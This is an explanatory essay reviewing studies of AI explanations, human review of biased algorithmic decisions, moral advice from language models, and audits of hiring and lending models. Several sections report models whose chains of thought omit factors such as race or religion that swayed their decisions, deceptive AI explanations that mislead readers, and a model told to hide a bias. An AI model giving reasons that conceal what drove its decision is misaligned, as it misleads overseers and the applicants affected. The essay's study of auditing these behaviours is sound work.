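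Each participant judged ten applicants, five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time, so it accepted women at two-thirds the rate of men. American regulators treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. About 60% of the participants also saw a bar chart explaining how much each trait had pushed the prediction towards "on time" or "late". These explanations were faithful because the model was simple enough for the bars to show its actual weights.

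When the bars showed gender, people rated the model's fairness 0.89 points lower on a five-point scale than people without explanations did. Ratings hardly changed when the bars showed university.

In both cases, though, the explanations made people's decisions less equal. Participants accepted 13 percentage points fewer women when they saw bars for gender and 7 points fewer when they saw bars for university, with no significant change for men. The researchers suggest that explanations help people rationalise the model's predictions, and participants' written comments fit this. Some people who saw no explanations judged a university by whether they had heard of it, while some who saw explanations wrote that an applicant from a women's college hadn't gone to a good university.

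Halfway through, the researchers told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths test. Some of the people who saw universities also learned which ones were linked to women. Participants then judged ten more applicants. Learning about both the bias and the link lowered ratings of the model's fairness, whether or not people had explanations. It also led people with explanations to accept 10 percentage points more women, but did not significantly change decisions among those without them.

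Much of the gain from combining explanations with disclosure only undid the harm from the explanations. People who had both made decisions that were about as equal as those of people who had neither. Every group also got the warning about bias, so some of the change may have come from practice or from a wish to please the researchers. Some participants were unmoved, and one wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

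Whether the explanations made decisions less fair depends on the standard of fairness. Goyal and colleagues used statistical parity, but women in their data did repay late more often, and the explanations slightly improved accuracy. A lender who wanted its predictions to track base rates, as Svea's did, could call the result an improvement. But the researchers meant the data to imitate the effects of past discrimination, which is a good reason not to accept this defence.

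### Overruling the right decisions

In every condition, participants' decisions were more equal than the model's alone. This doesn't show that they corrected its bias, because overruling a model at random can also narrow the gap between groups. Suppose an AI approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and a reviewer overrules 10 of its recommendations for each group at random. On average she will approve 58 men and 42 women, so the gap shrinks from 20 to 16 even though she ignored gender. If she had instead used all 20 overrides to approve women whom the AI had refused, the gap would have disappeared.

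A reviewer therefore has to identify which of the AI's decisions to overrule, and a general suspicion of the AI doesn't help her do that. According to Goyal and colleagues' summary of a 2022 study by Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, explanations that highlighted protected attributes made people see the AI as less fair, and people who saw it as less fair overruled it more often, even when doing so made the outcome less fair. For instance, a reviewer who is annoyed to see gender in an explanation might refuse a woman the AI had approved.

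Explanations may also affect people's decisions after the AI's advice stops. In a 2023 experiment on rental housing by Xinru Wang, Liang and Yin, which Goyal and colleagues also describe, explanations led people to make less fair decisions even after they had stopped seeing the AI's predictions. If a company removed a biased model, its reviewers could still be influenced by what they had learned from it.

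Other reviewers rarely overrule the AI. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Wilson and colleagues in which 528 people screened résumés with advice from simulated language models that preferred candidates of certain races. Even when the AI was only moderately biased, participants followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time. *BiasLab* (2026) adds that people without AI advice selected candidates from each racial group at equal rates, so the participants' bias seems to have come from the AI.

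The 90% is a maximum, not an average, but it shows how little a human reviewer may change the outcome. Suppose a biased AI gives 80 of 100 interviews to white candidates, when a reviewer working alone would give them 50. If the reviewer follows the AI in 90% of cases and decides the rest as she would have alone, white candidates still get 77.

People in the parole experiment followed the AI much less, perhaps because it was wrong half the time and its advice seemed random. People would find it harder to distrust a biased AI that is usually right about qualifications. An employer using such an AI could truthfully say that a human made every hiring decision, but this would be almost no evidence that the decisions were fair.

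### What makes a decision feel fair

Many studies ask people how fair a decision seems, without testing whether they can improve it. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, showed people fictional decisions that went against someone, such as a refused loan, and compared four styles of explanation:

- how much each factor had counted for or against the person
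- how much each factor would have had to differ to change the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation
- the most similar case from the past
- statistics about people of the same age, gender, income or occupation.

In one experiment, 325 people each saw one style of explanation or none, and the style made little difference to their ratings. In another, 65 people saw the same applicant turned down by four companies, each with its own style of explanation. This time the style did affect their ratings, and explanations that cited a similar case were rated lowest. For example, an insurer refused a driver called Sarah its cheapest rate and explained that a similar customer, Claire, had later had an accident.

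Anyone who thought Claire's accident was a poor reason to charge Sarah more had a point. But this style of explanation may describe the same statistical model as the other three, and a company that wants to seem fair can avoid using it.

The result of a decision can matter more to people than how the system treats different groups. Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, studied 579 workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers told them that an algorithm decided who would get a qualification that opens up better-paid work. Some workers saw nearly equal error rates across groups, while others saw very unequal ones, such as 2.6% for men and 10.7% for women. Each worker then received a pass or a fail, which the researchers had assigned at random.

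Workers who were told they had failed rated the process 1.04 points less fair on a seven-point scale. Unequal error rates lowered the rating by 0.41 points. Failing lowered the ratings even of people who had expected to fail. They had less reason than people who had expected to pass to take the result as a sign that the algorithm made mistakes.

This makes average ratings easy to manipulate. Suppose a biased algorithm passes 80% of applicants and an unbiased one passes 30%. By these estimates, the biased algorithm would get a slightly higher average rating, because the extra passes would add about 0.5 points and the bias would subtract only 0.4. Similar caution applies to ratings of moral advice from language models.

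Telling workers that the organisation published details of the algorithm had no significant overall effect on perceived fairness, but unequal error rates lowered fairness ratings more when workers were told this. This is a point in favour of transparency, since the ratings then depended more on how the algorithm treated different groups.

Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, reviewed 39 studies and found mixed results on explanations and transparency. Explanations made a news recommender seem fairer, while transparency raised perceived fairness in one study but had no significant effect in another. One study in the review may explain some of the disagreement. People thought a system less fair when explanations helped them understand that it had divided resources unevenly, and fairer when explanations showed an equal division. A truthful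 explanation of an unfair system should make it seem less fair, so there is no reason to expect explanations in general to move ratings in one direction.

### Feeling, detecting and correcting

Studies of explanations often fail to distinguish whether people feel that a decision is fair, whether they detect unfairness, and whether they correct it. The loan experiment measured ratings and decisions separately, and the two often changed in different ways. In the table, the first two rows compare people who had explanations with people who had none. The other two compare people's answers before and after they learned about the model's bias and the link between university and gender. The last column is the acceptance rate for women divided by the rate for men.

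| What people received | Rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Equality of their decisions |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation showing gender | Fell by 0.89 | Fell by 0.13 |
| An explanation showing university | No significant change | Fell by 0.10 |
| The facts about bias, without explanations | Fell by 0.42 | No significant change |
| The facts about bias, with explanations | Fell by 0.66 | Rose by 0.16 |

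People who saw gender on the chart became more critical of the model but followed its bias more closely. A survey showing that a company's reviewers were alert to discrimination would therefore not show that they were preventing it.

Even the lower ratings are imperfect evidence that people detected the bias. To show that people can detect unfairness, a study has to include fair systems and check that people rate them higher. Every model in the loan experiment was biased, so perhaps any chart that mentioned gender would have lowered the ratings. Wang and colleagues included both fair and unfair systems, and people told them apart, but they did so using a table of error rates for whole groups. ProPublica compiled that sort of evidence about COMPAS, and an explanation of a single decision doesn't contain it.

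### The case for explanations

The usual defence of explanations is that they inform people and let them challenge decisions. Some evidence supports the first claim. Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, asked 236 people to estimate house prices with an AI's help. One group got counterfactual explanations that gave ranges of values instead of single ones. This group's estimates were closer to the true prices than those of people with no explanation, and its members later chose to rely on the AI more often. The other two types of explanation had no significant effect.

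Relying more on the AI was useful there because its estimates tended to be better than people's own. In the loan experiment, following the model more closely meant accepting fewer women. An explanation that draws people towards an AI's answer helps when the answer is good and does harm when it is biased, so it does little to help a reviewer tell which it is. The people who got ranges were also no better than others at predicting the AI's estimates for new houses, which suggests they hadn't learned much about how it worked.

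In the loan experiment, the explanation alerted people to bias when it named gender, but US law already bars lenders from considering gender. A lender that obeys this law can still use a proxy, such as the applicant's university, and the explanation alone didn't alert people to that bias. Someone also had to tell them which universities were linked to women, and that information comes from data about many applicants.

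The argument about challenging decisions holds up better, mainly because these experiments didn't test it. Participants couldn't appeal, ask for more records or take the case to an ombudsman, and nobody lost a loan or stayed in prison because of their decisions. The Finnish borrower's case did depend on an explanation, but it took an ombudsman with legal powers to obtain it.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, found some support for the idea that explanations help people hold someone responsible. Simple explanations did not affect how much participants blamed an AI system, its developers or its users for a harmful decision. When the explanation cited something like race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more. So an explanation can direct a complaint at the right people if it admits the discrimination, but a company has good reason not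 to admit it.

These results support giving explanations, along with figures for whole groups, to applicants and investigators who can act on them, but not relying on explanations to make ordinary reviewers catch unfair recommendations. Trained loan officers might do better than people recruited online. To find out, a bank could add pairs of files that differ only in gender to its reviewers' queue, attach a biased recommendation to one file in each pair, and count how often the reviewers correct it. Reviewers who approve whatever the software recommends would fail this test even if they said the system was fair.

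## Moral advice from language models: rated highly, but by what standard

The reviewers in the loan experiment saw a prediction and sometimes a bar chart. A language model can also write a few paragraphs arguing that a decision was ethical, which is a broader claim than saying it was fair. If a lender charges all its customers ruinous interest, comparing groups may show no difference in treatment, but most people would still call the lending unethical.

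In studies where people rate moral arguments without knowing who wrote them, language models' arguments are rated at least as highly as those of students and a professional ethicist. But the raters mostly use their own standards, so it is hard to tell what a high rating means.

### The moral Turing test

A computer passes Alan Turing's original test if human judges can't distinguish its answers from a person's. In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser proposed a version that uses moral questions. A machine could fail this version by giving better answers than a human would, so they also suggested a comparative version, in which the judges decide whose answers are more moral. The machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

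Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran both versions of the test on OpenAI's GPT-4. They asked 68 students in an introductory philosophy course to explain in a few sentences why ten actions were or weren't wrong. Some were harmful, such as robbing a man at gunpoint, and others only broke a convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. The researchers paired the best student answer on each action with GPT-4's first answer. Then 286 American adults compared each pair on ten qualities, including which writer seemed fairer, more intelligent and more trustworthy.

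GPT-4 won on seven of the ten qualities, and the other three showed no significant difference. The researchers describe the overall effect as large (r = 0.64), but this statistic mostly reflects how consistently people favoured GPT-4, and the margins were modest. On fairness, the average participant chose GPT-4 in about one more pair than they chose the student, or roughly 5.6 to 4.4 for someone with a preference in all ten pairs. The lead was widest on intelligence, at about 6.5 to 3.5.

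At this stage, only seven participants guessed that a machine had written any of the answers. The researchers then revealed that one answer in each pair came from a chatbot and asked which it was. People were right about 71% of the time, so GPT-4 failed the original test, though it had passed the comparative one. Aharoni and colleagues suspect that people recognized GPT-4's answers by their quality. Participants mostly mentioned word choice and length, and GPT-4's answers were about 25% longer.

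### GPT-4o and the Ethicist

First-year students writing a few sentences are a weak benchmark. Danica Dillion, Debanjan Mondal, Niket Tandon and Kurt Gray used a harder one in a 2025 paper. Their first study compared a GPT model's moral explanations with those of a representative sample of Americans. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, people rated the model's explanations as more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful, and agreed with its assessments more often, though the differences were small.

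In the second study, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. GPT-4o scored higher than Appiah on almost every measure, including moral correctness, though their scores for nuance did not differ significantly. The raters could often tell which advice came from the AI, as they could in Aharoni and colleagues' experiment. Scientific American reports that the researchers credited language models with human-level expertise in moral reasoning "in some respects", and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus advised skepticism about such studies.

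GPT-4o may have seen some of Appiah's columns in training, which is one reason for caution. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They also showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would write in a similar style. The raters in their pilot study were people recruited online, business students, and a panel of academics and clergy.

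Some participants rated one piece of advice at a time on a seven-point scale, and they rated GPT-4's and Appiah's advice about equally. Others read both replies to a dilemma and picked the more useful one. They picked GPT-4's 57% of the time, and most of this preference came from the people recruited online, who picked it 60% of the time. The experts picked it 55.5% of the time, but only eleven of them did this task, and the true figure could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. This result therefore doesn't show that ethicists prefer GPT-4 to Appiah.

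The study came out in March 2026, but its advice dates from 2023. The best models are now far ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-4o and can probably write advice that people would rate even higher. Repeating the study with a current model would be useful, but a higher score would be just as hard to interpret.

### Writing, agreement and soundness

A reader might prefer moral advice because it is well written, because it agrees with what she already thinks, or because its argument is sound. Only the last is a good reason to believe that a decision was ethical.

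In Aharoni and colleagues' robbery example, the student writes that the robber hurt an innocent man to feed his addiction, while GPT-4 refers to the victim's right to safety and personal autonomy. Both reach the obvious verdict that the robber did wrong, so a preference for one answer can't show which of the two is better at working out what is right. People may just like the vocabulary of rights. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published response to the experiment, attributes GPT-4's advantage to style.

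The researchers asked separately which answer people agreed with, and GPT-4 led on that question too. But this doesn't show whether agreement raised the other ratings. The ten ratings tended to rise and fall together, as they would if people formed one general impression of each answer and used it for every question. Someone who thinks robbery is wrong because it violates rights will agree with GPT-4's answer, and may also call its writer fair and virtuous.

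Meincke and colleagues controlled style better by having GPT-4 imitate Appiah, but they acknowledge that their participants judged the substance of the advice and its delivery together. They did isolate the effect of knowing the source. In their main experiment, with 642 people, one group saw both replies labeled with their authors and chose the AI's reply 46.8% of the time. Another group saw the same replies without labels and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time. The labels alone therefore lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points.

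A third group saw only the dilemmas and said whether they would rather get advice from a human expert or an AI such as ChatGPT. They chose the AI 27.4% of the time. The rise from 27% to 47% might mean that people warmed to the AI after reading its advice, but some of it may be due to the change in question, from whom people would like to ask to which reply was more useful.

The researchers suggest that organisations could let people engage with an AI's arguments before revealing their source, although they warn that this raises questions about manipulation. A lender could do the same with its refusal letters, which would make the letters more persuasive but would not make the refusals more justified.

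Comparing the AI with an expert doesn't show that its advice is sound either, because experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* discusses MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgments about cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist rated how strongly each option served or violated four duties, and said which option was right overall. The program needed one answer per case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best it could predict what its own trainer would say. Similarly, advice that matches or beats Appiah's in a survey has met the standard of one respected columnist, as judged by people who may not share his principles. Amsterdam's officials also faced the metaethical question of whether any such standard could be the correct one.

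Researchers could test the effect of soundness alone by planting an error in the argument of a good piece of advice, such as a false claim about the case or a step that doesn't follow, while keeping the verdict, length and style the same. Any fall in the ratings would show that people had noticed the error, but none of these studies ran such a test.

### Honest and deceptive explanations

The closest experiment concerns news headlines, which researchers can check for accuracy. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system labelled the headline true or false, and participants could revise their answer. About half of this feedback was deceptive. Some participants saw only the label,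 while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an older OpenAI model.

One false headline said that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive health organisation, had announced an event called "Abort-a-Palooza". The honest explanation was that the organisation had said nothing about such an event. The deceptive one described a nationwide bus tour, with a campaign slogan and a stop in Raleigh. The deceptive explanation was more detailed because there were few facts to give about an event that nobody had announced.

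A deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation misled people further, raising belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowering belief in true ones by another 0.72.

Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. They conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive. They had not registered this comparison in advance. A more basic problem is that they measured how far people moved in either direction, and people who are already nearly right can't move far towards the truth.

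Suppose a reader rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 and always moves halfway towards whatever the AI tells her. An honest explanation moves her to 4.5, a change of 0.5, and a deceptive one moves her to 2.5, a change of 1.5. The deceptive explanation appears three times as persuasive, even though she trusts both equally. MIT Media Lab's project page *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* also lists a paper whose title calls deceptive AI systems that give explanations "just as convincing" as honest ones. That claim is safer than saying they are more convincing, but it is still troubling. If true and false explanations are equally convincing, the fact that an explanation convinced somebody is no evidence that it is true (a likelihood ratio of 1).

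Invalid logic made some deceptive explanations less persuasive. An explanation counted as logically valid if its truth would guarantee the AI's verdict. People believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation of it was invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations, and those who said they knew more about the topic were more inclined to believe false headlines after reading one.

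A valid argument from a false premise is harder to catch because the reader needs to know the facts. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), which reports an earlier and larger version of the study that included trivia, labels the statement "The black box in a plane is black" as true. It labels as deceptive an explanation that the box is bright orange so that people can find it after a crash. But flight recorders are orange. The mistake may only be in the table of examples. If it was in the experiment, several researchers missed it even though each had been checking the facts.

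A borrower whose refusal letter says that applicants like him usually default is in a similar position. He can follow the logic but can't check the premise. He may also reject the moral principle behind the argument, as the Finnish tribunal did. People judging headlines don't face this second problem, so the experiment probably understates how hard it is to judge a moral argument.

### Imitation or verification

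In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) objected to judging machine morality by imitation, before language models could write moral advice. Such a test rewards answers that convince the judge, so a system can pass by deception or with poor reasoning. They instead propose that engineers make a system's decision-making transparent and explicitly represent the norms it follows, so that people can verify in advance how it will behave. For example, a lending system might contain an explicit rule against using gender, and an auditor could confirm that every decision is checked against it.

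Thomas and Hussain (2023) add in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test* that the test examines conversation, while morality is mainly about actions. A model could write an excellent essay against sex discrimination and then give women lower credit scores. The experiments with Appiah's column would not reveal this, because GPT-4 and GPT-4o never had to decide anything.

Bohn (2024) defends the test in *The Moral Turing Test*, arguing that passing is enough to show an AI can act morally but failing proves nothing. A machine that fails because its answers are too good may therefore still be able to act morally. The best argument for a behavioural test is probably that we have no better test for people. A bank can't inspect the norms in a loan officer's head, so it interviews her, watches how she treats customers, and eventually trusts her.

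That argument supports a long test of conduct much better than it supports a comparison of short passages. The bank also knows from experience that few people can pretend to be decent for years. It has no comparable experience with a language model, whose developers may have trained it to produce answers that people rate highly. An unfair system with that training could do as well on a survey as a fair one.

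Verification also has problems. A language model doesn't keep its norms in a list that an auditor can read, so Arnold and Scheutz's proposal would rule out most systems that now write moral advice, or at least require a separate component to check their decisions. Transparency doesn't guarantee good behaviour either, as Amsterdam found when it piloted Smart Check. Someone also has to choose the norms before anyone can verify that a system follows them.

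A moral Turing test could meet Thomas and Hussain's objection by using decisions instead of essays. Judges would get unlabelled loan files, some decided by a machine and some by a human officer, and try to tell which were which. But if the officer had favoured men, a machine that copied her would pass, and a fairer machine might fail because its decisions looked different. Asking the judges which set of decisions was more ethical would avoid this problem, as long as they had enough files to compare decisions for men and women with similar finances.

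## Hiring and lending by language models: stated reasons that omit the cause

People who see only a machine's decisions can't tell why it made them. A language model can write out its reasoning before it decides, but this text, called a chain of thought, is also the model's output and can leave out something that changed the decision. An overseer who reads it to check for discrimination could therefore miss it, even though the text looks more trustworthy than a refusal letter written afterwards.

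To test whether stated reasons are faithful, an overseer can give the model two versions of an application that differ in only one attribute. If the decision changes and neither chain of thought mentions the attribute, the stated reasons may have omitted the cause. This adds a check of the stated reasons to the standard test for discrimination by people, such as nightclub bouncers. A single changed decision is weak evidence because language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same application can get a different decision the second time. The overseer therefore needs to test many pairs.

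### Counting the flips

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned this test into an automated audit that needs only black-box access. They look for unverbalized biases, which are factors that systematically shift a model's decisions but that its stated reasons don't cite. A factor has to meet two conditions:

- Changing it flips decisions in one direction more often than in the other, by more than chance would explain.
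- Among the pairs where the decision flips, the model cites the factor as a reason in at most 30%.

AI models do most of the auditing. One reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might sway a biased reader, such as gender or tone of writing. Another writes two versions of each application, meant to differ only in one factor. A third checks whether the versions differ in anything else, and this check removed 42% of the suggested factors. It removed résumé length because the longer résumés also listed more achievements. It also removed college prestige, because swapping a community college for Harvard often turned a two-year degree into a four-year one.

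For the first condition, Arcuschin and colleagues use McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results. It ignores pairs in which both versions got the same decision and compares only the flips. If b pairs flip one way and c pairs flip the other way:

statistic = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a lender's model judges 2,500 pairs of loan applications that differ only in whether the applicant belongs to a majority or a minority religion. It approves only the minority version in 224 pairs and only the majority version in 131. Minority applicants get 93 more approvals, a difference of 3.7 percentage points. If religion made no difference, the 355 pairs with different decisions would split about evenly. The test statistic is 93²/355, or about 24.4, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in a million attempts. In an audit that tests a hundred factors, some will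 appear to matter by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues require stronger evidence for each factor when they test more of them.

The 30% limit in the second condition is more debatable. Some of the 355 flips are random, and in those the model is right not to cite religion. If religion caused only the surplus of 93 flips and the model cited it in every one of them, it would have cited religion in 26% of all flips, and the audit would still report an unverbalized bias. A rate just under the limit is therefore weak evidence that the model left anything out. This objection doesn't seem to apply to most of the reported biases. In the six examples that Arcuschin and colleagues describe in detail, the models cited the factor in 1% to 12.4% of flips.

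The audit can also err in the other direction, because it counts a factor as cited even when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast, a model from xAI, sometimes noted a loan applicant's demographics and called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If a model wrote this but race still affected its decision, the audit would drop race from its list of hidden biases, even though a false denial misleads an overseer more than silence does.

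To test the audit, the researchers instructed a model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The audit caught 34 of the 40 secret biases. It also correctly avoided flagging any of the 40 biases that they had told the model to state openly. But the secret instructions were to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other, which is far easier to detect than a shift of three percentage points. A clean result is therefore stronger evidence against a large hidden bias than against a small one.

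### Results for seven models

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on three tasks: choosing whom to interview for a software engineering job, approving loans, and admitting students to a selective university. The table shows how many models had each kind of unverbalized bias, and its size in percentage points.

| Task | Favouring women | Favouring racial or ethnic minorities | Other biases |
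|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 models, 2.8 to 5.1 | 5 models, 2.7 to 5.1 | Fluent Spanish (1 model, 4.0) |
| Loans | 5 models, 1.5 to 2.8 | 2 models, 2.0 to 6.0 | Good English (3 models, 2.1 to 4.8), formal tone (2 models, 3.3 to 4.4), minority religion (1 model, 3.7) |
| Admissions | 3 models, 2.6 to 6.0 | 4 models, 2.6 to 5.8 | None |

Every gender bias favoured women, and every racial or ethnic bias favoured the minority group. The researchers suggest that developers may have overcorrected when they trained models not to disadvantage these groups, but they have no direct evidence. A third of the reported confidence intervals include zero. However, the intervals seem to treat the two versions of each application as unrelated samples, which makes them too wide, so McNemar's test is more reliable.

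A model missing from a cell of the table may still have the bias. In most such cases, it cited the factor too often for the bias to count as hidden. Grok had no unverbalized biases in admissions, largely because it discussed demographics openly. For instance, it wrote that one applicant was probably from an underrepresented minority, judging by her name, and that this "adds diversity value". OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also favoured minority applicants but seldom mentioned race.

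### One set of finances, two verdicts

The 3.7-point difference by religion in the invented example is the real result for Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic. In one pair, the two versions of Miguel Garcia's loan application differed only in a sentence about his religion. Claude rejected one version, treating his debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, treating the same ratio as a concern that his creditworthiness outweighed. It did not cite religion in either decision.

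In another pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude noted that this was far more than janitors usually earn, suspected fraud and refused the loan. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same income strong and approved the loan.

The same fact counted against one man and not the other, as with the Finnish borrower's missing income data. A loan officer who read only the refusal couldn't see this and would probably find the decision sensible, since an income like that deserves closer checking.

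An overseer learns little from a chain of thought that doesn't mention religion. Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the flipped decisions and left it out of the other 87.6%. A model whose decisions didn't depend on religion would presumably never cite it. The likelihood ratio is then 1/0.876, or about 1.14, so an overseer who was 70% confident that religion played no part should become about 73% confident.

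### When a shift is unfair

Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" to mean any systematic shift in decisions. They caution that the factors their audit detects are candidates for further investigation, not findings of discrimination, since some may be legitimate criteria missing from the model's stated reasons.

English proficiency shows why the caution is needed. In the hiring task, it changed the acceptance rate by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Many jobs require good English, so an employer could defend using it. In the loan task, Google's Gemma 3 12B approved more applicants when their English was flawless, but cited their English in only 1% of the decisions that flipped. Grammar is weak evidence of whether someone will repay, especially when the lender already has a credit score, and it can be a proxy for national origin.

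To test whether the models preferred Spanish speakers because speaking another language is a useful skill, the researchers added fluent French, German or Mandarin to résumés instead. In four models, Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5 points, while French and German changed it by between −2.5 and 2 points. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. This suggests that the models were responding partly to ethnicity, although each comparison used only 200 pairs, so the differences could easily be noisy.

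Whether it is unfair to favour women or minorities depends on the fairness standard. Two applicants with identical finances and different religions are alike in every way that the Finnish tribunal thought relevant, so treating them differently fails individual fairness. A university might reply that it gives extra weight to applicants from disadvantaged groups to narrow a gap between groups. People can argue about that policy if the university states it, but not if the model attributes every decision to grades and essays. In that case, the university itself may not know that it has such a policy.

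### Realistic hiring instructions

A model can also pass a simple test for bias and fail a more realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) first ran the usual kind of test. They gave the model the same résumé under different names and told it not to discriminate. The gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from the careers page of Meta or General Motors. In some tests, they also told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

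With these details, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always favouring Black candidates over white candidates and women over men. In one model from the French company Mistral, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The gaps remained about as large after the researchers deleted a possible cause, the phrases praising diversity in Meta's description of itself.

Requiring the model to reason before it answered didn't reliably reduce bias. Given Meta's description, three commercial models had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps vanished when the models wrote out their reasoning, then came back when the researchers added the instruction about the top 10%. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on anonymised résumés in Singapore, also found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and sometimes increased it. In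 Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo's *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested older models, asking for reasons made the models up to 40% less likely to hire a candidate but did not consistently narrow the gaps between men and women.

The bias also didn't show in the reasoning. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, but found no mention of race or gender as a reason with either method. They then looked at Claude Sonnet 4 in a setting where it chose Black and female candidates for interviews 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision on 63 résumés flipped when the candidate's race or gender changed, and there was no acknowledgment of this in its reasoning. Some of those flips may have been random, but a gap of that size means many were not.

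### Editing race and gender out of the model

Since instructions failed, Karvonen and Marks changed the models internally. As a language model reads, it turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers called activations, and passes them through a series of layers. Researchers have found that a concept such as race often corresponds to a particular direction in these numbers. Karvonen and Marks' edit has four steps, which they carry out separately for race and gender at every layer:

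1. Give the model many short texts about people of each group, and average the activations for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other to find the direction in which the groups differ. Rescale the result so that numbers that naturally vary a lot don't dominate it.
3. Measure how far along this direction each group's average lies, and take the midpoint.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move its activations along the direction until they reach the midpoint, and leave everything else about them unchanged.

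If v is the original list of activations, u is the direction (scaled to a length of 1) and m is the midpoint, the edited list is:

v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v·u is the résumé's position along the direction. Suppose texts about white people average 6 on this scale and texts about Black people average 2, so the midpoint is 4. The edit moves a résumé at 5.5 down by 1.5 and a résumé at 2.5 up by 1.5. Both end up at 4, so later steps in the model can't use this direction to tell them apart.

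In four models with downloadable weights, the edit cut the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to below 1. It lowered two of the models' scores on a broad knowledge test by less than half a point. The two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points, which an employer might notice.

The edit also worked on résumés without names. To these, Karvonen and Marks had added membership of an alumni group at either a historically Black college, such as Howard or Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured graduates of the Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this preference, even though the researchers had found the race direction using texts unrelated to these colleges. This is good evidence that race was a cause, rather than prestige or location alone, and much better evidence than anything the models wrote about their decisions.

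After the edit, an explanation that doesn't mention race is also more accurate, because race now has little effect on the outcome. But Karvonen and Marks considered only race, as Black or white, and gender, as male or female, so the edited models could still be biased by religion or age. The edit also requires access to the model's internals, so a rejected candidate can't perform it or check that the employer is using the edited model.

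### Models from 2023 to 2026

Most of these results concern models from 2024 and 2025, and the direction of bias may have changed over time. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested fourteen models on matched pairs of candidates for about 6,000 real American job postings. The candidates in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. Each model judged 24,024 of these pairs, and thirteen of the models also judged pairs of one man and one woman.

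The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 percentage points and men by 1.9. For comparison, a field experiment that sent fictitious applications to 108 large American companies had found a 1.6-point gap in favour of white names. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured white candidates. Nine favoured Black candidates, by up to 3 points, although two of those results could be due to chance given the number of models tested. Ten of the twelve later models with gender data favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

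Gao and colleagues think that developers' training first reversed the old bias and is now moving models towards neutrality. That may be right, but their evidence of the old bias comes from a single model. Gerszberg and colleagues tested several models from about the same period, including GPT-3.5, and found that they were on average 14% more likely to hire women. Most of those models also offered women less pay, so the direction of a bias can depend on the question asked.

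Which groups a model favors also depends on the country. In Singapore, *Small Changes, Big Impact* found that résumés suggesting a Chinese or Caucasian man did better than those suggesting a Malay or Indian woman. The résumés were anonymous, but models could infer ethnicity from the languages a candidate spoke and gender from hobbies. A developer who had trained a model to treat Black and white Americans equally might not have noticed this bias.

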